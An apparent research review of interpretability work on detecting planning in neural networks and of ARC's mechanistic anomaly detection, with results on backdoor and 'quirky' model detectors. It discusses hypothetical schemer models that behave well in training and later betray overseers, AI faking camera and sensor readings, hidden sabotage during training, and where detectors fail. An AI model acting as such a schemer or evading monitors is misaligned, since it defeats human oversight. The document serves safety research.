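Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, confirmed much of this by studying the weights of a similar network. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across all squares. They found 59 that tracked the future path of the player or a box. Erasing what these path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

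The weights between the path channels carry out most of the algorithm:

1. Weights that respond to the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time. For example, activity in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right. Some weights extend paths backward from the targets, and weaker ones let a path turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path. These can spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
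4. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good paths. After they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. They also made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network could then solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

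Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The network fits the definition of search better than the chess network does. The competing paths are candidates, the strengths of their activations act as scores, and the suppression between them selects among the paths. However, the network compares directions square by square, not complete plans. It also has no score for a path's length, although training penalised every step. It tends to take shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

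The second study did not need to train probes for properties chosen beforehand, but people still labelled the channels by comparing them with movements in the game. They could not label 21 of the 96. The labels matter less once the weights are known, because a statement like "Activity in this channel spreads one square to the right" is true whether or not the channel represents a box's path.

### Planned rhymes

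*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning in a language model. Some internal state must cause a later word (forward planning), and the same state must also shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). Being able to predict the later word from the activations is not enough. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model has no need to plan them.

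The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". To trace where the word came from, they replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy made of 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

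Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a line suited to "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made "green" a likely last word, but only if the researchers added it at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time, and the earlier words often changed to suit it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

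Lindsey and colleagues chose the task and the word to trace, but they did not have to guess where a plan would be or that it would involve a particular word. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their copy of the model lacked the right features.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". Only the largest model wrote "an" reliably. Setting the features for words like "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely.

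With the couplets, by contrast, the researchers could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time by changing features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. But the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old line had, so there was little sign of backward planning. For these tests, the researchers had to decide beforehand that a plan would concern a particular word or sound.

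### A general test for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to detect planning without fixing the planned word or its distance in advance. They let the model finish its output and then looked for features that meet two criteria:

- The feature promotes some later token, in the sense that this token is among those whose probability the feature most directly raises.
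- Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token no longer appears.

The researchers call it improvisation if a feature promotes the later token but matters only just before it. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

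Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote a line ending in "habit", but no feature met both criteria. Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 were inconclusive. In some inconclusive cases, the later token was already in the prompt, so the feature might have been responding to its appearance there. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense, which could mean that it removed a plan or only damaged the model.

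Researchers using this method choose less in advance than with the others, but they still assume that a plan is about a single token. A plan to mislead a reader over several pages might have no such token. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing which features led to it. This would require finding a pattern of activations that corresponds to that action.

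### Readable information and used information

Probes are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, even in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Directly changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for interventions based on a probe. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent.

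The gap was much wider in language models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested open models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, on couplets. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line, which might suggest that all three form a plan at the line break.

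The researchers then ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of lines that switched rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
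|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

The line break had little effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The other models appear to use the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme, even though a probe can read the rhyme at the line break in some of them. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026) reached a similar result for most open models with up to 30 billion weights, using a different method to change activations.

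In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, about nine-tenths of the best result from replacing all the activations at the line break in a single layer. The study used only five pairs of lines, and the researchers had chosen to look for rhyme. They also note that information inserted at the line break might affect the model even if the model does not normally read it there.

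### Why absence is harder to show

A researcher can show that a network plans by finding one state that corresponds to something later and demonstrating convincingly that the network uses it. Ruling out planning is harder, because the researcher has to exclude every state that could play this role, in any format and on any relevant input. Nainani and colleagues used a set of about 16,000 features for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. For a 100-token prompt, this gives about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and token, not counting plans that involve several features at once.

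A short calculation gives the value of a failed search. Suppose a developer thinks the chance that a model plans in some situation is p, and a test detects such planning with probability r and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model plans is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose there is a one-half chance that a network plans, and let r be the probability that an experiment would detect planning if it were present. Finding nothing lowers the chance that the network plans to only 43 per cent if r is 0.25, but to 5 per cent if r is 0.95. None of these experiments measured r for planning in general. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rules for finding rhyme features miss a fair number, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

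A developer could estimate r by training networks to plan in known ways, mixing them with networks that do not plan, and giving them to testers who don't know which is which. The estimate would apply only to similar kinds of planning. A test that reliably finds planned rhymes might still miss a plan to copy files, because finding that plan would require looking for something else in another part of the network.

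Ma and Rui replaced all the activations at the line break, so their test did not depend on knowing how the model might encode a rhyme. The near-zero result for Llama-3.1-70B is therefore stronger evidence than a failed search for features, because it counts against a plan stored at that position in any format, including nonlinear ones that a probe would miss. It does not exclude a plan at another position. The model might also have used information from both the line break and the last word, and relied on the last word when the two disagreed, so a better test would disrupt both.

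Evidence against planning can also come from explaining how a network produces its output without it. For the carrot couplet, Nainani and colleagues found features for sounds and for the idea of compulsion, and the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in the larger Qwen-3 models, which retrieve the rhyming sound from earlier in the text when they are near the end of the second line. These accounts make planning unnecessary as an explanation only to the extent that they are complete. Nainani and colleagues required their selected features to recover just 60 per cent of the model's original prediction, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

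The evidence also has to cover the inputs that matter. Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next, so its behaviour on one couplet is weak evidence of how it will write its next program. An account based on weights can cover inputs that no one has tried, as the Sokoban study partly does, but that network is tiny compared with a language model. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, and they expect models that train on the consequences of their own outputs to face more pressure to plan.

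## The claim that an output was produced for the usual reasons

To show that a model never deceives, a developer has to rule out every form of deception. A less demanding claim is that the model produced a particular output in the same way as its outputs on a trusted set of inputs. The developer doesn't need a list of dangerous mechanisms to check this claim. If the model behaved well throughout the trusted set, any output that involves a mechanism not used there warrants a closer look.

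Mechanistic anomaly detection is the search for outputs that a model did not produce for the usual reasons. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owners use the model to choose between plans for keeping the diamond in the vault, but the model predicts only images. If a thief took the diamond and fed the cameras a convincing recording, the images would be the same as if nothing had happened.

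The owners might still learn something from how the model arrives at its prediction. They start with cases in which nobody tampered with the cameras. The model then predicts a specific pattern, with the same diamond in the same place and all the camera angles consistent with each other. Christiano assumes that this pattern can be explained by the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, without reference to how training produced the weights. If the model works by simulating physics, the explanation might be that the simulated atoms stay where they are, so light reflects off them in the same way in every frame.

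Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the fake reflects light in exactly the same way. The predicted images do not change, but the old explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay where they were. Christiano thinks this holds even for a replica accurate to the last atom. Normally the arrangement lasts because small disturbances cannot break it up, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance that left an identical arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that if a thief could somehow keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably define the thief's actions as not stealing it.

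Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual objects, such as factory widgets whose measurements are far from the average. Christiano's version flags an input only when the model handles it in a new way, however ordinary or strange the input itself looks.

### The rule

Christiano's proposal uses five terms:

- f is a function that combines the model with some property of its output. Here f(x) is 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe on input x, and 0 if it does not.
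- D is the trusted set.
- x\* is a new input for which f(x\*) = 1.
- π is an explanation of the regularity on D, which is that f is so often 1.
- ε is a small tolerance. The developer sets it higher than the share of the regularity that could be due to tampering or other bad reasons.

The developer needs a tolerance because a complete explanation of a good predictor would include the small chance of tampering, even if D contains no case of it.

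In the simplest version, π is a list of separate reasons, and each reason k accounts for a share p_k of the regularity, with the shares adding up to 1. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the bad ones together account for less than ε. A set of reasons S could therefore be the full set of good ones only if

sum of p_k over S ≥ 1 − ε

Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". For the new input, the rule considers every plausibly good set and takes the worst case:

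score(x\*) = the smallest share of f(x\*) that any plausibly good set explains

A low score means that someone could leave out whatever lies behind the new case and still explain almost everything that happened on D.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and π contains three reasons why the diamond appears safe:

- Quiet (0.6): nobody tries to steal it.
- Guard (0.395): someone tries, and a guard stops them.
- Recording (0.005): someone steals it and feeds the cameras a recording.

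| Set of reasons | Share of the regularity | At least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|
| quiet, guard, recording | 1.000 | yes |
| quiet, guard | 0.995 | yes |
| quiet, recording | 0.605 | no |
| guard, recording | 0.400 | no |

No single reason reaches 0.99 either, so only two sets are plausibly good. If a guard stops a thief in the new case, both sets explain it, the score is 1, and the rule accepts the prediction. If the new case involves a recording, the set containing only "quiet" and "guard" explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the rule flags the case.

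The rule does not depend on what the reasons are. Suppose the reason with a share of 0.005 were that the lock jams and the thief gives up. The rule would still flag the case, even though the diamond would be safe. Setting ε too low causes the opposite mistake. With ε = 0.001, the set without the recording falls short of the required 0.999, so every plausibly good set includes the recording and the rule accepts the theft.

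The rule therefore needs no feature labels, although people still have to judge what happened in the vault when they choose D and ε. The bridge premise, that mechanisms which did no harm on D will do none now, is not always true. Barnett's simulated spacecraft, which learned to land on red pads, would fly to a red crater by the same mechanism, and even a perfect detector would accept its output. The method is meant for failures in which the model uses a mechanism it did not use on D.

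### How finely to divide the reasons

The verdict depends on how π divides the reasons, even when the network and its inputs stay the same. Suppose the thieves whom guards stopped in D had used 79 kinds of tool, all equally common. If π lists a separate reason for each tool, each has a share of 0.395 / 79 = 0.005. A set that omits the reason for crowbars still retains 0.995 of the regularity, so the rule flags a thief with a crowbar, although D contains many such thieves. Suppose instead that π combines "guard" and "recording" into one reason, "someone tries to steal the diamond and the cameras go on showing it", with a share of 0.4. No plausibly good set can omit that reason, so the rule accepts the recording.

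Christiano gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and the regularity has a billion equally important causes. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. A developer could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do on D.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a more serious version of this problem. Every new input has some property X that is rare on D, such as a blue van outside the vault at 7:43. Someone could split every reason in π into a part that applies when X is true and a part that applies when X is false. The parts for when X is false would still explain almost everything on D, but they wouldn't apply to the new input, so the rule would flag every new input.

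Christiano hopes to exclude such splits in one of two ways. If the argument for a reason never uses the assumption that X is false, perhaps it should also count as explaining cases where X is true. Or the developer could fix a single π at the start and allow only parts of it. If the van doesn't appear in π, no part of π depends on it. For the same reason, he wants choosing a part of π to be like picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily.

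If the developer fixes π at the start, π determines how finely to divide the reasons. That would be enough if each network had only one good explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings between algorithms and one tiny XOR network. Two sound explanations of a large model might well divide its reasons differently and disagree about a new case. A 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who had returned to ARC, describes a newer plan that would leave people less freedom in choosing an explanation. The plan is to learn one explanation of the whole network during training, with roughly as many parameters as the network, instead of a separate explanation for each question. Nobody has shown that the parts of such an explanation would separate recordings from guards.

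### New dates and novel defences

Mark Xu of ARC discussed the proposal with Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2023. Filan described a model that is trained only on the first 40 days and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour would have to include the step "the check for day 50 has always come out negative". That step fails on day 50, so a detector could raise the alarm without anyone knowing what the model was about to do.

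Xu saw that this reasoning also produces false alarms. A model that had never processed a date later than 2023 would set off the detector on the first day of 2024. He thought this would be tolerable if new inputs came from the same distribution as D. With a million clean examples, he expected about one false alarm per million inputs, and people could inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list.

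His figure is right for a single rare mechanism, but there may be many such mechanisms. By a standard estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next input involves an unseen mechanism is roughly the share of examples whose mechanism appeared only once. If 20,000 of the million examples each involved a mechanism found in no other example, about 2 per cent of new inputs would raise an alarm. More data would reduce this rate, but perhaps slowly.

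The problem is worse when the AI faces situations unlike those in D. Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that if D contained no attempted thefts, his method might flag a clever defence as readily as a recording. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, pressed this objection after he left. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. Nothing in D involved nanobots or the physics behind them. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this rescue and exclude a faked image.

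Matolcsi suspected that a robber with an unfamiliar drill would be enough to cause a false alarm, whereas others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. He was not sure the disagreement had a clear meaning, since nobody had an algorithm whose results they could compare. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi's 2025 series of posts, listed false alarms among the biggest objections.

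### Two sensors with a common cause

ARC replies that the owners want the diamond to be safe, for whatever reason, and want the cameras to show it because it is there. Xu writes that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason". The owners therefore need a way to specify the point in the causal chain at which the diamond is safe, without including everything that led up to it.

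Christiano proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose that the diamond is present in half of the cases in D, and that each sensor then registers it. If the sensors were independent, both would register a diamond in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of cases. In fact they both do so in 50 per cent. The diamond's presence explains the difference, because it is a common cause of both readings. The revised rule has three steps:

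1. Take the parts of π that explain at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on D.
2. Keep only those that also explain, for the new input, why the camera shows a diamond and, separately, why the plate registers its weight.
3. Flag the input if any of the remaining parts fails to explain why both things happen together.

Suppose the AI builds a wall that stops a thief, which never happened in D. To explain the camera image, π must include the step from the wall to the diamond being safe. To explain the agreement on D, it must include the step from the diamond being safe to both sensors registering it. Together these steps explain the joint reading, so the rule accepts the wall. If the AI instead tampers with each sensor, one piece of tampering explains the image and another explains the weight. Both sensors failed at once in very few cases in D, so π can leave out the combination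 of the two pieces of tampering, and the rule flags the input.

Xu illustrates the difference with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall, the fourth triggers one sensor, and the fifth triggers the other. An AI that picks the cheapest way to make both sensors register a diamond would pull the last two. The revised rule is supposed to reject that choice and accept building the wall.

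ARC applies the same idea to the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally. Two sensors 25 cells apart each fire on 0.1 per cent of time steps. By chance, the far sensor would fire exactly 100 steps after the near one on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 per cent, mostly because gliders travel between them. Christiano wants a test that flags cases where two different gliders happen to hit the sensors at the right times, but accepts cases where one glider hits both, even if it came from an unusual source such as a machine that fires gliders. The basic rule would probably flag the machine's gliders. He hoped the version with two sensors would accept them, but was not sure it would work.

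One difficulty is that anyone who can explain why the camera shows a diamond and why the plate registers its weight can deduce that both happen. The rule needs a kind of explanation from which this conclusion does not automatically follow, and Xu admitted that this requirement sounds absurd. It is also unclear what a correlation between two sensors could mean in a single case. Christiano thought ARC's method of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights could make sense of it.

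Filan also objected that if a competent AI sets out to fake both readings, its plan is a common cause of both. Xu answered that the explanation would have to go through the particular steps by which the AI tampers with each sensor, though he called this part of the subject confusing. His answer also seems to leave room for a fake diamond with the right look and weight, because a single object then causes both readings. The agreement on D could be due equally well to the diamond staying on the plate or to some object with that look and weight staying there, and the fake passes under the second description. A third sensor that tests the stone's chemistry might catch the fake, and Christiano expects a realistic version to use many more than two relationships.

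Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal that relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If the model drops half of the AI's planned actions and predicts the result, an honest defence may fail, but the cameras will agree that the diamond has gone. Half of a plan to fake the images might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. He liked the idea but pointed out that robbers can tamper with cameras too. If an honest AI protects every camera from a robber, dropping half of its actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, and the images disagree. ARC had no solution to this when he wrote.

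### A schemer's usual reason

Christiano hoped that the same method would detect deceptive alignment. His example is a model that predicts videos but wants to maximize the number of paperclips. On D, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Its answers on D vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During the rebellion, its answers vary with its strategy. Christiano hoped that these would count as different mechanisms even though the same parts of the network carry them out.

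A schemer is a model that behaves well in order to gain power later. Matolcsi doubts that its betrayal would have an unusual reason, because a schemer always takes whichever action helps it most at the time. It is honest in training and later turns on its overseers for that same reason. Defining the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal may bring back false alarms.

Suppose the network gives each possible action a score and takes the one with the highest. Two explanations fit its behaviour on D:

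- Broad: the network takes whichever action scores highest.
- Narrow: the network gives the honest answer, because the honest answer always scores highest.

On the day of the betrayal, the broad explanation still applies but the narrow one does not. Xu's treatment of the day-50 check amounts to choosing the narrow one. But suppose a harmless planner has always locked the vault because locking it scored highest, and one night calling the police scores higher for the first time. A detector that counts the outcome of every such comparison as part of the usual reason would flag both this planner and the schemer. To treat them differently, a developer would need either to know what the actions are or to have a principle for deciding which comparisons may change. The first option would make the claim depend on content again, at least where the comparison takes place inside the network, and nobody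 has proposed a usable principle for the second.

Matolcsi adds that a schemer might already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. If these account for 2 per cent of the regularity on D and ε is 0.01, every plausibly good set must include at least part of whatever mechanism produced them. If that mechanism counts as a single reason in π, its later use is allowed under the rule.

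False alarms may matter less here than in the vault. A developer who is worried only about betrayal can shut the system down after each alarm, have people examine the case and retrain the model if necessary. Christiano thought this might be acceptable for deceptive alignment. He warned, however, that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or people might be unable to judge the flagged cases. This approach also requires alarms to be rare enough for people to examine them properly.

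### A slow model as the standard

According to Matolcsi, ARC often worked on an easier problem that avoids the question of what counts as a usual reason. Suppose developers have a trusted model T, which reaches good answers slowly through long written reasoning. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, and worry that U might be a schemer. If both models answer only yes or no, the definition of an anomaly is simple:

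x\* is anomalous if U(x\*) ≠ T(x\*)

The detector must find such cases in about the time that U takes, without running T. This may be possible in principle because U learned to reproduce T's answers, so something inside U may still encode T's answer even when U gives a different one.

ARC's rough plan was to find parts of U that do the same job as parts of T. Matolcsi called the plan vague and thought it was hopeless in the worst case. In his example, U is a strong chess network and T is an exhaustive minimax search that would take an astronomically long time. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activations with parts of the search. He was nearly as pessimistic about realistic cases, in which U might answer in a single pass while T writes out its reasoning, searches the web and consults people.

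The variant makes clear what an alarm means, but it replaces a claim about why U gave an answer with a claim about which answer U gave. If U reached the same answer as T in a completely new way, that would not count as an anomaly. U must also be limited to tasks that T can do, even if T does them slowly.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to separate

Even a perfect definition would be of little use without a practical way to tell mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, one chooses a smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails after a few choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice.

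A number with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. If n is prime, its only prime factor is n, so the condition holds trivially. For 561 it holds by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. They pass the test for a different reason from primes, and the result doesn't show which reason applies. Someone who used the test to look for a prime with some unusual extra property might find a Carmichael number instead, much as a planner looking for images of a safe diamond might find a way to fake them.

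Better tests than Fermat's separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so these numbers are not a true counterexample to the claim that different mechanisms can always be distinguished. But there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from Fermat's, and people used Fermat's for a long time before they had them. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same output and no known efficient method can tell them apart. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

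If no efficient procedure can distinguish the mechanisms, interpretability tools would fail along with anomaly detection. Training a model to report tampering honestly would also fail, because there would be no efficient procedure for it to learn. Christiano calls this an extremely weird situation, since in some sense the model itself would not know whether the diamond was there. Developers might then have to make sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than faking the images.

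### The state of the idea in 2026

Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of this would work, though he expected most of it to work if any of it did. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Winer could not explain how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly deprioritized the work, and Winer listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

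In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, explains the delay. He still believes that explanations of a network's regularities will help developers define training objectives by what causes those regularities. But ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. The rule applies ε to an explanation π, so it can't be used until π is found.

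*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a post by Erik Jenner and collaborators, proposes developing detectors through experiments instead of first looking for a principled account of reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output on one input would change if another example had counted for more in training. Under this approach, two inputs involve the same mechanisms to the extent that the model's outputs on them depend on the same weights. This definition can be computed, but it may not correctly separate outputs produced for different reasons. Christiano's paperclip model uses the same parts of the network to predict honestly and to deceive, so its two kinds of output might depend on largely the same weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language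 Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports detectors that did well on some tasks but none that was effective across all models and tasks.

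## How well anomaly detectors work

Instead of Christiano's rule, researchers have tested simpler detectors that do not need an explanation π. These measure how much a model's processing of a new input differs from its processing of trusted inputs. Testing a detector requires a model that sometimes answers for a different reason, and researchers must know when it does, so they usually train one for the purpose.

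### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" models, which the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2023. These models answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. When asked whether 12 + 14 = 36, a quirky model should say no for Alice and yes for Bob. The two rules often lead to the same answer. For example, the model should reject 12 + 14 = 50 for both names.

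The results cover ten tasks on which the researchers trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five tasks were arithmetic, and the others concerned city populations, cities' hemispheres, science questions, text sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted set contained only questions that the model should answer as Alice, drawn from the easiest quarter. The test set mixed Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector therefore had to accept correct reasoning on harder questions than it had seen and still flag Bob's rule.

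Each detector combined a set of measurements with a scoring rule. Most used the model's activations. Others used estimates of how the answer would change if one disabled each attention head, or features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. A common scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for trusted inputs, and Σ describes how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a difference of 5 from the average counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Another rule, the local outlier factor, measures whether an input is more isolated than its nearest trusted neighbours.

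These detectors are "online", meaning they score each input as it arrives, using only the trusted set. An "offline" detector also receives the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are Bob's. The best offline rule, quantum entropy, finds directions in which the batch varies much more than the trusted set does. This helps if the batch contains many anomalies of one kind, as it did here. EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were different.

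### Results by model and task

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With quantum entropy on activations, the average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, with large differences between tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 each | 1.000 each |
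| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Llama's average somewhat understates how well the detector works. On hemispheres, science questions and sentence pairs, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. Without those three tasks, its average would be 0.90. The science questions also had an unintended flaw, because the right answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy ones and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, but the detector was still close to guessing on populations.

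Online detectors did worse, with a best average of 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. A detector that rephrased the question and measured how far the answer shifted scored 0.506 on Mistral, no better than chance. Only the online figures are relevant for an act that must be stopped the first time it happens.

### What the detectors had picked up

In EleutherAI's first version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". Detectors averaged 0.95, but they could have done so by detecting that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the test set used the other twelve, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. With the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, the change improved detection only on modular addition and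 made it much worse on many other tasks, so the earlier detectors had evidently relied in part on the name.

The new version does not fully remove this problem. A model has to represent which group a name belongs to before it can apply the matching rule, and a detector could respond to that representation instead of to the rule. The modular addition results are some weak evidence of this. Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob, yet the offline detector separated the two groups perfectly.

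The detectors worked about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed (0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama) as when they differed (0.964 and 0.766). This is encouraging because Christiano wanted to flag unusual reasons behind ordinary-looking outputs. But a detector that responded only to the group of names would produce the same pattern.

In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted the Mahalanobis detector's success well:

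separation = (squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob) / (total variance of the activations)

Llama had less separation than Mistral. Most other detectors based on activations succeeded and failed in the same cases. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis and local outlier detectors correlated at 0.97, so running both adds little protection. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

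### Functional attribution

Detectors that read activations can also fail on models trained to hide anomalies from them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani use the model's loss instead. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record the loss on each input after each change. The loss rises as the model gives less probability to a chosen answer. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together.

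Suppose that under four small changes the loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Another ordinary aeroplane might give 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which is a perfect correlation. An image that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a hidden pattern might give 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which has no correlation with the first series. The general formula is

score(x) = Agg over z in D of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

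D is the trusted set, ℓ is the loss, and w ranges over weights close to the trained ones. ŷ is the answer the unaltered model gave, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Agg combines the results for all the trusted inputs. By default the researchers take the mean, and they replace covariance with correlation so that inputs with unstable losses do not dominate. A low score indicates an anomaly.

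Their explanation of why this works concerns backdoors, behaviours that someone plants in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. A backdoor must not spoil the model's ordinary answers, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting those answers, and the loss on triggered inputs should move independently of the loss on normal ones. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90 per cent of the sensitivity of normal inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. The argument is weaker for a schemer like Christiano's paperclip model, which has no separate machinery for deception.

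For images, the researchers used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned. They measured a defence by its effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

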